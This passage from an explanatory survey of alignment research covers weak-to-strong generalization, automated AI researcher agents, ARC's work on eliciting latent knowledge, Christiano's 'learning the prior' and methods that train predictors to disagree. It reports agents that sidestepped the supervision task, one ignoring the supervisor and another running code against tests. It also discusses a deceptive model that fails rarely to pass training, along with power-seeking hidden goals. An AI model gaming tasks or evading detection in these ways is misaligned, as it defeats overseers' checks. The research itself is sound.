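On the language benchmarks, the added term raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the weakest supervisor and the largest student. Students also copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But the term did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it didn't help much on some datasets. It also relied on outside information, because the researchers set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch counted as "yes", which suited benchmarks whose labels they had balanced.

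The confidence loss reinforces the student model's existing predictions. This helps if those predictions are its best estimates of what is true, but the loss would equally reinforce confident predictions of what people will say.

Two of their other attempts resemble ARC's proposals. Stronger weight decay, a simple penalty on complexity, gave no significant improvement. A penalty for giving different answers to rephrased questions didn't help on the datasets they tried. No single method worked well on every task. Training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped on chess. Fine-tuning the student first on the text of the conversations, without any ratings, helped on preferences between ChatGPT answers.

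Burns and colleagues warned that their student models may have been less prone to imitate their supervisors than future models will be. The students hadn't learned to predict small language models in pretraining, and larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisors' errors. A model pretrained on human writing, however, has been trained extensively to predict people. The experiments also used tasks that people can do, so the pretraining data probably contained good answers to similar questions, and superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out.

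### Automated researchers take up the problem

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later tested a reversed cross-entropy loss, which swaps the roles of the student's and the supervisor's probabilities. If the supervisor gives its answer a probability of p, the student's loss is ln(p / (1 − p)) higher when it contradicts that answer than when it agrees. This difference is 4.6 when p is 0.99 but only 0.2 when p is 0.55, so the student can easily contradict an unsure supervisor. In tests with GPT-2 models on a harmlessness task, the reversed loss consistently beat the standard one, while the confidence term helped only slightly.

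Theorists have mainly asked when a student will outperform its supervisor, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). Some relate the size of the improvement to how much the student's answers differ from the supervisor's.

The largest gains came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR of a 4-billion-parameter student supervised by a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The student's task was to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

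One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relied partly on consistency. If the student gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, it should give A the same chance when B comes first. The agents adjusted the student to make its judgments confident and consistent, without using correct labels. But a human simulator could do well on this measure too, since people's preferences between two answers usually don't depend much on the order.

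The agents also had help that developers won't have when nobody can answer the questions. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR calculated from those labels. They could therefore discard methods that made the student confidently wrong. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised the same difficulty about choosing the strength of a penalty, but here the agents were choosing the whole method.

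Results on other tasks were mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking math answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of extracting the model's own opinions was too crude.

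Some agents looked for ways around the problem. One ignored the supervisor after noticing that the most common answer to a math question was usually right. Another ran code against tests instead of judging it. The researchers understood the tasks, so they were able to catch and disqualify these entries.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior. One was deception, which they define as a model under pressure stating something it privately knows to be false. Anthropic reports that, on the deception benchmarks, the agents' methods closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers, who could not revise them. The agents' best method also worked on a held-out benchmark and on a model 4.5 times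 as large.

This is good evidence that training can make a model more honest where a benchmark can detect its lies. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures because they were easy to score, and they contrast them with eliciting latent knowledge, which they consider hard to supervise.

### What ARC works on now

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer concentrates on penalties for reporters. It first turned to the reasons behind a prediction. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example, where the problem is to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay there from a prediction that somebody will tamper with the cameras. ARC hoped to understand why the predictor normally predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, then flag any case where it predicts this for a different reason.

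The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the current agenda, reports that work on this idea is mostly on hold. Nobody has managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC is instead working on the more basic question of why models achieve a low loss at all.

Its main tool is the mechanistic estimator, a program that estimates a property of a network, such as its average output, from the weights. The estimator must never assume that the network behaves similarly on tested and untested inputs. In the essay's example, each number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and 60 of the first 100 numbers checked score +1. Extrapolating from this sample gives an average of 0.2. A mechanistic estimator instead starts from a general argument that the scores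 should average zero. It applies that argument to the unchecked numbers and adds the known total of 20 from the checked ones, so its estimate is 20 / 2³⁰, or about 0.00000002.

ARC wants to use such estimators to estimate how often a model would act catastrophically, and then train the model to lower that rate. Sampling is poorly suited to this. If a model fails on one input in a million, a test on 1,000 random inputs has a 99.9% chance of missing the problem. A model might also behave well on every test input because training had taught it to look good. An estimate based on the weights could differ between two models that give identical answers in training, so the equal-loss argument wouldn't apply to it.

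So far, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure that a general argument wouldn't account for. ARC hopes to record this structure as it forms during training, since it might be impossible to recover from the finished weights. ARC concedes in the essay that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this kind.

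ARC would also have to define what counts as good behavior, which the essay calls the most neglected part of the agenda. A definition based on people's approval would again have to distinguish making the world better from making people think it is better.

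## Using human judgments of which rule is plausible

Most people would know at once that "husky" refers to the dog, not the snow. Paul Christiano proposed a way to use such judgments in training in *Learning the prior* (2020), a year before the report on the diamond and the camera. Barnes worked with Christiano on a simplified version, named it imitative generalization and explained it with the husky photos.

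### A prior nobody chose

Suppose developers have a labeled dataset D and want labels for new inputs D\*, which come from a different distribution. In Christiano's example, D contains forecasts from the last few years and D\* contains questions about the next few. The usual approach is to fit a network to D and run it on D\*. Its answers then depend on a prior that nobody chose for its merits. Training may return the model with the smallest weights, the one gradient descent finds most easily, or the one that still works best when some of its units are removed. Christiano objects that none of these is close to what a person would ideally believe after learning from D.

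Networks with the wrong prior need more data than they otherwise would. Christiano argued in *Better priors as a safety problem* that the wrong prior is also dangerous, because the learner may do better by learning a good prior and reasoning with that instead.

For example, suppose a programming language requires every character to appear ten times in a row. A program that takes 1,000 characters in a normal language takes 10,000 in this one. But suppose an interpreter, a program that runs code written in the normal language, takes 100 characters in the normal language and therefore 1,000 in the repetitive one. The original program can then follow in the normal language, adding another 1,000 characters. The total is 2,000, so a prior that favors short programs favors this roundabout version over the direct 10,000-character one.

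A network might similarly develop an internal reasoner whose assumptions about the world are better than the network's own prior. Christiano suspected that the simplest reasoners of this kind would have goals. Many goals would lead such a reasoner to predict accurately while people could check its predictions, but some of these goals would lead it to do something catastrophic once people could no longer check.

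This argument is theoretical, and Christiano was unsure how serious the problem would be in practice. Rohin Shah suggested that general methods for preventing hidden goals might also handle this case without a human-like prior.

### From labeling by hand to a background text

If both datasets are small, developers don't need machine learning. They can pay somebody to study D and then label everything in D\*.

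If D\* is too large for that, people can label a random sample of it, and a network can learn to imitate their labels and label the rest. The network then only has to label inputs from the distribution it trained on, while people apply old lessons to new inputs.

When D is too large to read, Christiano proposes using a background text, Z, that states the lessons of D in a few pages. For forecasting, Z might contain some ways to extrapolate trends, a few assumptions about the world, and estimates of important numbers. It can also express uncertainty, for instance that each person with a certain disease infects between two and three others. Someone who reads Z can judge how plausible it is and, assuming it is true, predict the label of each example without considering the others.

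Training then looks for the text that maximizes

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over every labeled example (x, y) in D. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms, as long as the examples are independent once Z is given.

| Part of the objective | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Prior(Z) | How plausible Z is before anyone has looked at D | People's judgments, which a network can learn to imitate |
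| f | The probability of label y for input x if Z is true | A network that imitates the predictions of people who have read Z |
| x and y | The training inputs and their correct labels | The dataset D |
| Z | The background text | A search for the text with the highest total |

After the search, people use the winning text, Z\*, to label a random sample of D\*, and a network learns to imitate those labels. People also supply the prior, whereas inverse reward design needed one but did not specify its source. People would struggle to assign an absolute probability to a few pages of text, so Christiano and Barnes both suggest asking them which of two texts is more plausible.

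The network f is trained only to predict what a person would say after reading Z, not to predict the correct labels in D. A commenter on Christiano's essay worried that f might store facts about the dataset in its own weights, where nobody could read them. Christiano replied that this would not help f. A fact about the data improves the score only if it is in Z and changes what a person would predict.

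This also distinguishes the method from a simpler idea, suggested in response to Barnes, of training a model to make predictions and explain them, and penalizing explanations that sound suspicious. Nothing in that scheme makes the explanation match the reasoning behind the predictions. The model could label photos using white pixels but cite fluffy coats in its explanation. In imitative generalization, people make the predictions from the text, so a text about fluffy coats scores well only if fluffy coats help them label the photos correctly.

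### Two descriptions of a husky

In Barnes's version of the husky example, the labelers are familiar with dogs but don't know breed names and have no guidebook. Suppose they give a text describing the dog a prior of 1% and a text stating the white-pixel rule a prior of 0.001%, so the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of the dog description. These numbers and the others in this table are made up. The table uses natural logarithms and 1,000 labeled photos.

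| Text | Probability a reader gives each correct label | Log prior | Log fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear description of the dog | 99% | −4.6 | −10.1 | −14.7 |
| White pixels | 99% | −11.5 | −10.1 | −21.6 |
| Vague description of the dog | 98% | −4.6 | −20.2 | −24.8 |
| A list of all 1,000 correct labels | 100% | −693 | 0 | −693 |

The clear dog text and the white-pixel text fit the photos equally well, so the difference between their totals, 6.9, comes entirely from the logarithm of the prior odds. A learner whose own prior favored white pixels by 100 to 1 would have chosen the white-pixel text from the same photos.

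The last row shows how the prior helps prevent memorization. A list of the correct answers fits D perfectly but is useless for new photos. People would have no reason to expect that particular list, and if they considered all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists equally plausible, its prior would be far too low for that list to be selected.

The vague description is more troubling because it scores 3.2 lower than the white-pixel text. It has the same high prior as the clear description, but it leaves readers slightly less sure about each photo, and over 1,000 photos these small losses add up to more than its advantage from the prior. At these rates, its lead would run out after about 680 photos. People can therefore use the human prior to choose between rules that fit equally well, but they also have to be able to put the intended rule into words that others can use.

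Barnes expects this to be difficult even for dog breeds. Teaching somebody to recognize a breed from examples is probably much easier than explaining how to recognize it, because people rely heavily on unconscious pattern recognition. A diagram of each breed's main features might help.

Barnes intends this procedure for questions where the relation between inputs and answers is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples, but a network could learn it from a large dataset. Identifying huskies doesn't require the procedure, since guidebooks to dog breeds exist.

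### Is only IID generalization left?

Christiano originally wrote that the generalization now comes entirely from human beliefs, because the network only handles random samples from D\*. One reader asked whether the strange prior comes back through the network that imitates people. Christiano answered that developers can draw as many samples from D\* as they like, and that networks do fine when the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs.

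Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, replied to Christiano with a counterexample. Suppose a model trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. It can't tell whether it is still in training, but it could follow a policy of giving a catastrophic answer at random with probability 1/(10N). The chance that it gets through training without doing so is

(1 − 1/(10N))ᴺ ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

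and the chance that it gives at least one catastrophic answer afterward is

1 − (1 − 1/(10N))^(10N) ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.63

With 10,000 training answers, for instance, the policy would fail once in 100,000 answers on average. It would pass training about 90% of the time, then fail at least once in the next 100,000 answers about 63% of the time, even without any distribution shift.

Collecting more answers lowers the failure rate that can go undetected, but the number of possible failures doesn't fall if the model answers proportionally more questions in use. If a model gives N held-out answers without failing, developers can be 95% confident only that it fails less often than about 3 times in N. That still allows up to 30 failures on average over the next 10N answers. This would be excellent for identifying dog breeds, but it isn't reassuring for a system whose worst answers are catastrophic.

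Christiano agreed that the method constrains only the average quality of the answers, and that developers would need something else for failures too rare to appear in training. One candidate is adversarial training, which searches for inputs on which a model fails and trains on those, but it requires knowing what counts as a failure. Without human labels for D\*, developers might find the worst answer and not recognize it, and the model might not behave well even on average. Christiano aimed to reduce the problem to one of robustness.

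That gain is real but narrower than the original claim. Evan Hubinger agreed that training on samples from the distribution where the model will be used helps a lot, because it makes the behavior correct in the limit of infinite data. With finite data, training could still produce a deceptive model that misbehaves a small percentage of the time. Kokotajlo's calculation shows that such a model could pass, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

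A random sample of D\* also represents only the questions available when developers draw it. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later analysis of the proposal, points out that a model could learn to track the passage of time or recognize when nobody can modify it any longer. Next year's questions differ from this year's in such ways. Shah made the related point that training rewards the model for generalizing as people do, but a power-seeking model could also give human-like answers for as long as that was useful.

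### Searching for a good text

Nobody knows an efficient way to search through every possible text several pages long. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a paragraph, and most changes produce nonsense. Christiano suggested having people write candidate texts, or propose small changes to the current one, and training a network to imitate what they do. Developers could then search that network's outputs, which would mostly be texts a person might have written.

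The search also creates its own distribution shift. A network that imitates human judgments of plausibility will make mistakes, and a search for the highest total will tend to find texts that the network rates too highly, much as a policy can exploit errors in a reward model. Barnes's procedure therefore collects new human judgments during the search and retrains the networks on the texts under consideration. This keeps each network close to its training distribution, but people must keep judging texts until the search ends.

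Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole method. The closest experiments use language models to propose hypotheses in ordinary language, which has become much easier since 2020.

*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) is the closest to the original idea. It applies Bayes' rule to concepts expressed in words and learns the prior from human judgments. The learned prior was important for predicting how people would judge new cases and for doing well on the tasks. This is encouraging evidence that a human prior is learnable and useful, but people can pick up the concepts in this study from a few examples, while Christiano's method is meant for datasets that nobody can absorb.

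In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), a language model suggested rules for what makes a machine produce a noise, and revised them as results came in. The prior favored shorter or simpler rules. Rules in natural language matched human behavior better than rules in formal languages, and allowing rules to hold only some of the time improved the match further. This is relevant to Goodman's problem because a rule's length depends on the language it is written in. English has a single word for green but needs a sentence to explain "grue". Preferring short English descriptions therefore builds in some human judgments about which categories matter, without anyone having to write them down.

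*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) keeps a collection of complete hypotheses, weights each one and averages their predictions. Christiano also wanted Z to represent a range of possibilities instead of a single best guess. In the paper's classification version, a mistake makes a hypothesis's likelihood 19 times lower than a correct answer would. Two hypotheses that make no mistakes keep their starting odds relative to each other, as in the husky example.

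Here those odds come from a language model rather than from people. The prior is the model's distribution over text after a general prompt. The method can draw hypotheses from this prior but can't practically calculate a given hypothesis's probability, because that would mean summing over all the ways the model might express it. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so its prior may well be closer to a human one than an image classifier's is. But using it without asking people would bring back Christiano's original complaint that the system relies on a prior nobody has endorsed.

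### Judging a thousand claims at once

A few pages can't hold everything that a large network learns from a large dataset. If Z grows to the size of a library, people can still use it to make predictions, because they need only the passages about similar dogs to answer a question about one dog. It would be much harder for them to judge how plausible Z is as a whole.

Prior(Z) is the probability that everything in Z is true. Suppose Z contains 1,000 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, Prior(Z) is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If they are either all true or all false, it is 0.99, which is about 23,000 times higher. A person who checked the claims one at a time would give the same judgments in both cases. If any claim is certainly false, Prior(Z) is zero.

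People could instead judge whether a small change makes Z more or less plausible. They then wouldn't have to estimate absolute probabilities, but the effect of changing one claim can depend on many other claims.

Geoffrey Irving, working with Shah and Hubinger, looked for ways to build the overall probability from judgments that people can make. This would be simplest if each claim depended on only a few others. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes Irving's counterexample, a chain of sentences that starts by comparing huskies to wolves and changes slightly at each step until it reaches a sentence about the color of ripe tomatoes. Neighboring sentences have nearly the same meaning, so their truth is strongly correlated, while sentences far apart are almost independent. Each sentence is closely linked to many others, and there is no natural place to divide the chain into separate groups.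 Bowman and colleagues moved gradually between points in a language model's internal space and got mostly grammatical sentences, which shows that language models can produce chains of this kind.

Another hope is that people could judge every pair of claims, or every group of some fixed size, and calculate the rest. An example with a four-sided die shows that this can fail:

- The number is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 1 or 4. Each claim is true half the time, and any two are true together a quarter of the time. All three are true together a quarter of the time, whenever the die shows 1.
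- The number is 1 or 2; it is 1 or 3; it is 2 or 3. Each claim is still true half the time and any two are still true together a quarter of the time, but all three can never be true together.

Someone who saw only single claims and pairs of claims couldn't tell these cases apart. If two AI systems debated Z's plausibility before a human judge, a dishonest one could cite the pairs as evidence for a set of claims that can't all be true. Similar examples exist for groups of claims of any size.

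With three claims about a die, an honest opponent could point out the contradiction. Shah suggests either preventing arguments of this type where the assumption behind them fails, or making sure that a reasonably simple counterargument always exists. Irving wanted to understand failures of such assumptions well enough to choose safety margins. Both are clear research questions, but neither has an answer that would let people judge a library.

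### Keeping up with ordinary training

Even if people could find and judge a good text, their forecasts might be worse than an ordinary network's. Christiano noted that someone with a few pages of notes wouldn't do as well as someone who had spent years practicing on D. A method that needs far more resources and performs worse is easy to abandon, so Christiano wanted his method to match ordinary training at least on inputs from the same distribution as D.

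Christiano's plan for going beyond human ability was to help people use a much larger Z. In a debate, two AI systems would argue about what to predict if everything in Z were true, quoting only the relevant passages. In amplification, a person would split a question into smaller ones and pass them to copies of a model trained to answer such questions. Z could then be too long for anyone to write down, and another network would produce any part of it on request. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to somebody who can spend a few hours with Wikipedia before answering each question. The answers would be better than any unaided person's, but they would still reflect human judgment about which conclusions follow from which premises.

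About a year later, Christiano had largely moved away from this plan. A trained network's weights already compress what it learned from D, so Z needs to contain only about as much information as the weights do. But a text that matches the network's performance might have to look a lot like the weights. Christiano conceded that this seemed really hard and might in some sense only restate the original problem. Irving also thought that Z would probably end up being the weights.

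*Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes a podcast interview in which Barnes said that no version of the idea seemed likely to work, and that the only versions that would do roughly the right thing were completely impractical.

### An annotated network

If Z has to resemble a network, people need a way to read it. Barnes proposed making Z a neural network with written notes on its parts. A note might say that neuron 327 detects dog ears, or that the last neuron detects huskies. The search would adjust the weights and the notes together, and people would judge whether the notes made sense.

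This would solve some of the problems with plain text. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label photos. With written instructions alone, they would have to work through the numbers for every pixel. With an annotated network, they could check whether the detectors for pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat had responded, without knowing how the detectors worked.

The notes could also be wrong. A snow detector labeled "husky detector" would do just as well on the original photos, so the fit to D can't reveal the mistake, and people have to catch it using their prior. Somebody who looked at the connections might see that the detector responds only to white ground, not to ears, tail or coat, and would then judge the annotated network implausible. This requires notes detailed and accurate enough for a person to follow what the network computes.

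Chris Olah had a similar idea, often called microscope AI, in which people study a trained network to find out what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves, without running the network on the task. Barnes's version would search directly for a network that people can understand. Both depend on progress in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.

Two leading interpretability teams have recently focused less on understanding networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team spent years trying to break networks into understandable components and explain how those components produce behavior. Over the past year it has moved toward work likely to improve safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehavior that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in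 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse engineering. These decisions partly reflect urgent needs elsewhere, so they don't show that a full account of a network is impossible. But an annotated Z would need something close to one, because people using it have to match the performance of the network it came from.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates that in a language model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of the directions in which individual neurons respond have one main function, and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts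 as one function and how many weak responses the estimate includes.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether written descriptions of neurons can predict what the neurons do, which is closer to what Barnes needs. They had AI agents study and describe neurons in a 35-billion-parameter model. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong responses with ones predicted from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those responses could repair.

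However, telling relevant passages from random text is a fairly easy test. A snow neuron labeled "husky" would pass the equivalent test on the original photos, since random photos would rarely contain either. In another of their tests, which is more useful here, a model used the descriptions to write new passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A wrong label would be more likely to fail this kind of test, because a picture of a husky on grass, made to match the label, wouldn't activate a snow neuron.

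Developers can also translate a network's activity directly into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations and a third to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training, and they helped reveal cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. However, the training rewarded accurate reconstruction and didn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or understandable to people. Barnes's objective would add the harder requirement that people make correct predictions from the descriptions.

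## Examples on which the candidate rules disagree

People can often settle what a label means without describing it. Someone who couldn't explain how to recognize a husky can still label a photo of one standing on grass. Such a photo is disambiguating data, meaning that the candidate rules give different answers on it.

The original husky photos fit more than two rules. Besides the dog rule and the white-pixel rule, a model might apply the label to any photo with a husky or snow in it, or only to photos with both. One added photo can remove rules that thousands of ordinary ones leave standing:

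| Photos and labels | Dog rule | White-pixel rule | Husky or snow | Husky and snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary photos | All right | All right | All right | All right |
| One husky on grass, labeled "husky" | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| One other dog on snow, labeled "not husky" | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Only the dog rule gets both added photos right.

Most learners don't discard a rule after one mistake. Suppose each rule gives its own answer a probability of 99%. A photo of a husky on grass then multiplies the odds in favor of the dog rule over the white-pixel rule by 99. A learner that started at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the white-pixel rule would still favor it by about 10 to 1 after one such photo, but after two it would favor the dog rule by about 10 to 1. Moving the coin in a small share of CoinRun's training levels helped for the same reason.

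### When an example equals a penalty

Adding a photo can have exactly the same effect as adding a penalty, although the photo changes the inputs on which developers compute the loss and the penalty changes the formula. In the earlier model with two weights, a photo of another breed of dog on snow has the features (0, 1) and the label 0. The model predicts w₂ for it, so its squared error is w₂², the same term as the penalty on w₂ that produced the right answers. The penalty on w₁, which suited a snow detector, equals the squared error on a photo of a husky on grass with the label "not husky". A stronger penalty corresponds to more copies of the photo.

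Developers can write any labeled example as a penalty by adding λ × ℓ(f(x\*), y\*) to the loss, where x\* is the new input and y\* is its label. They can't always do the reverse, because a penalty on a deep network's weights may not correspond to any photo they could label. For an image network, a labeled example is usually more practical because anyone can take a photo.

### Rewriting film reviews

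People can also produce disambiguating examples by editing ordinary ones. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to make positive film reviews negative and negative ones positive, changing only what was necessary. A rewritten review of a horror film is still about a horror film, so the genre no longer predicts the label. The workers didn't need to know which shortcuts a model might use.

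A small text network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of rewritten ones. After training on both kinds, it classified 81.7% of the original and 92.0% of the rewritten reviews correctly. BERT did better than the small network on the rewritten reviews. But on another task, deciding how two sentences are logically related, its accuracy fell by more than 30 points when workers had revised one of the sentences. The editing took about five minutes per review, and payments to workers for the whole study totaled about $10,800.

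Edits can also teach a model to ignore useful evidence, as *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) explains. Suppose a review calls a film "captivating" and gives it eight stars. If an editor changes only "captivating" to "dull", the negative review still has eight stars, so the rating looks as uninformative as the genre. Editors seem to make quite different choices. When two people rewrote the same review for Kaushik and colleagues, only about a quarter of the places that either edited were edited by both.

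### Training predictors to disagree

An editor works on one example at a time and may never think of the case that matters. DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), instead searches for the ambiguity during training. It needs labeled training data and unlabeled inputs from the setting where the model will be used. In the paper's example, the labeled photos show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabeled ones include cows in the desert.

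The network has a shared body and several output heads, each of which makes its own predictions. Training minimizes

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ × Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ × Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p)

The first term is each head's ordinary loss on the labeled photos. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled photos, or how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. In the last term, pᵢ is how often head i gives each label to the unlabeled photos, and p is how often developers expect each label. This term stops a head from disagreeing with the others by giving every unlabeled photo the same label.

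Lee and colleagues penalize mutual information rather than rewarding disagreement, because a head could disagree with another on every unlabeled photo by using the same feature and giving the opposite answer. If both labels are equally common, two opposite heads have mutual information of ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as two identical heads. If the unlabeled photos contain equal numbers of huskies on snow, huskies on grass, other dogs on snow and other dogs on grass, the dog rule and the white-pixel rule agree on exactly half of them, and their mutual information is zero.

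Developers then ask for labels on the inputs where the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most right. If two heads disagree on a yes-or-no question, one correct label is enough to choose between them. Labeling random inputs is less efficient. If the heads disagree on 10% of inputs, 16 random labels have about a 19% chance of missing every disagreement.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photos of birds. In the training photos, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. They measured each model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified worst. DivDis with two heads and 16 labels reached 82.4%. An ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose between its members raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned much the same rule. In another comparison, DivDis did better with four labels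 than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

On the tissue images from Camelyon17, it reached 90.4% accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital, while the best of five other methods that used unlabeled images reached 86.7%. It did less well on celebrity faces, where the training data already included some counterexamples. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a method whose settings the developers had chosen using labels for each group. Without those labels, the other method's accuracy fell to 40.6%.

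People can sometimes choose a head without labeling anything new. In one test, each image joined a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck, and the two always matched in training. A heat map of one training image showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the labels were about vehicles could pick the right head. Judging plausibility is much easier here than in Christiano's method, because there are only two candidates and neither is a long text.

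### D-BAT and the choice of unlabeled inputs

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT at about the same time. It trains one model normally, then trains a second to fit the labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabeled inputs. For two classes, the penalty on each unlabeled input is

−ln(p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. If both give "husky" 99%, the penalty is about 3.9. If one gives it 99% and the other 1%, the penalty is only 0.02.

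D-BAT provably works in a simple case where color and shape predict the label equally well. If the first model uses only color, and the unlabeled inputs cover all the color-shape combinations missing from training, the second model will use only shape. In an experiment with ten digits, each in its own color during training, an ordinarily trained model scored 12.3% when the colors were random, while the better of the two D-BAT models scored 90.2%. On household objects, where no single shortcut was so strong, D-BAT scored 51.1% and ordinary training 50.4%, a difference within the noise.

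The D-BAT paper describes another way the method can fail. If the unlabeled photos come from a different camera, the second model can follow the white-pixel rule on photos from the old camera and reverse it on photos from the new one. It then fits every label and disagrees with the first model on the unlabeled photos without having learned anything about dogs.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that both methods depend heavily on the mix of unlabeled inputs. D-BAT works best when the shortcut gives the wrong answer on all of them, because it rewards disagreement on every input. DivDis works best when the shortcut is right on half of them. If the shortcut were always wrong, the correct pair of heads would be exact opposites, which DivDis penalizes. When the mix was not the best one for a method, its accuracy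 on the images of digits and vehicles fell by up to 30 percentage points.

If the shortcut is right on every unlabeled input, neither method can do better than chance. The shortcut and the intended rule then agree on every input in both collections, so the methods have no disagreement to find, and the equal-loss argument still applies to inputs outside those collections.

Inductive bias also matters. Using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. For the same labeled data, Benoit and colleagues could choose unlabeled data that made one architecture generalize well and another guess at random, or the reverse. Training more than two predictors brought no meaningful improvement. In all these experiments, the best predictor was always selected at the end, so the difficulty was in training one that had learned the right rule.

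Both methods are now baselines for newer ones. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) removes the need for a separate set of OOD inputs. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) uses a few labeled examples to give more weight to the heads that fit them best, without retraining. *DIVERSE* (Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues, 2026) adds small adjustable layers to a single trained network and searches for settings that keep its accuracy but change its predictions. This avoids training many networks, although the reported tests use small images.

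### Choosing which examples to label

When labels are expensive, developers often request them for the inputs a model is least sure about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch et al., 2026) explains that this works badly if the model has learned a shortcut. A model that follows the white-pixel rule may be 99% sure that a husky on grass isn't a husky, so this method would never select that image for labeling, even though the label would correct the model.

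An ensemble can reveal such cases even if each member is overconfident. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) trained ensembles of three networks on digits whose color matched the label perfectly. The networks were fully confident but disagreed on nearly all the test images. This disagreement is a clear sign that the training data are ambiguous, but it hardly narrows down which images to label.

Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues instead use records of where each input came from, such as the country or the camera. They average the model's uncertainty over each source and request labels for inputs from the sources with the highest averages. Taking equal numbers from every source would waste labels, because photos of birds from Spain and Portugal may show much the same species against the same backgrounds, while photos from Iceland may not. Their method improved accuracy on the worst group more than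 standard methods did, but it requires the records to be related to the shortcut in some way.

Data from a few very different hospitals can be more useful than data from many similar ones. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives theoretical support for this, using γ to measure how differently the shortcut behaves across environments. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the right rule. In one setting where learning is possible, the number of examples needed is proportional to 1/γ², so doubling γ cuts that number to a quarter.

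Developers also need to know whether a model uses a pattern they have found. *UNMASK* (2026) searches text datasets for attributes that correlate with a label, then tests whether the classifier relies on them. A model may use only some of the shortcuts in its data, and developers would waste effort on examples that break correlations it doesn't use.

### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman apply the same idea to goals. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, define the term as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. They expect this to be needed often, because the features that define a goal can stop occurring together when the world changes, as the coin and the right-hand end of the level did in CoinRun.

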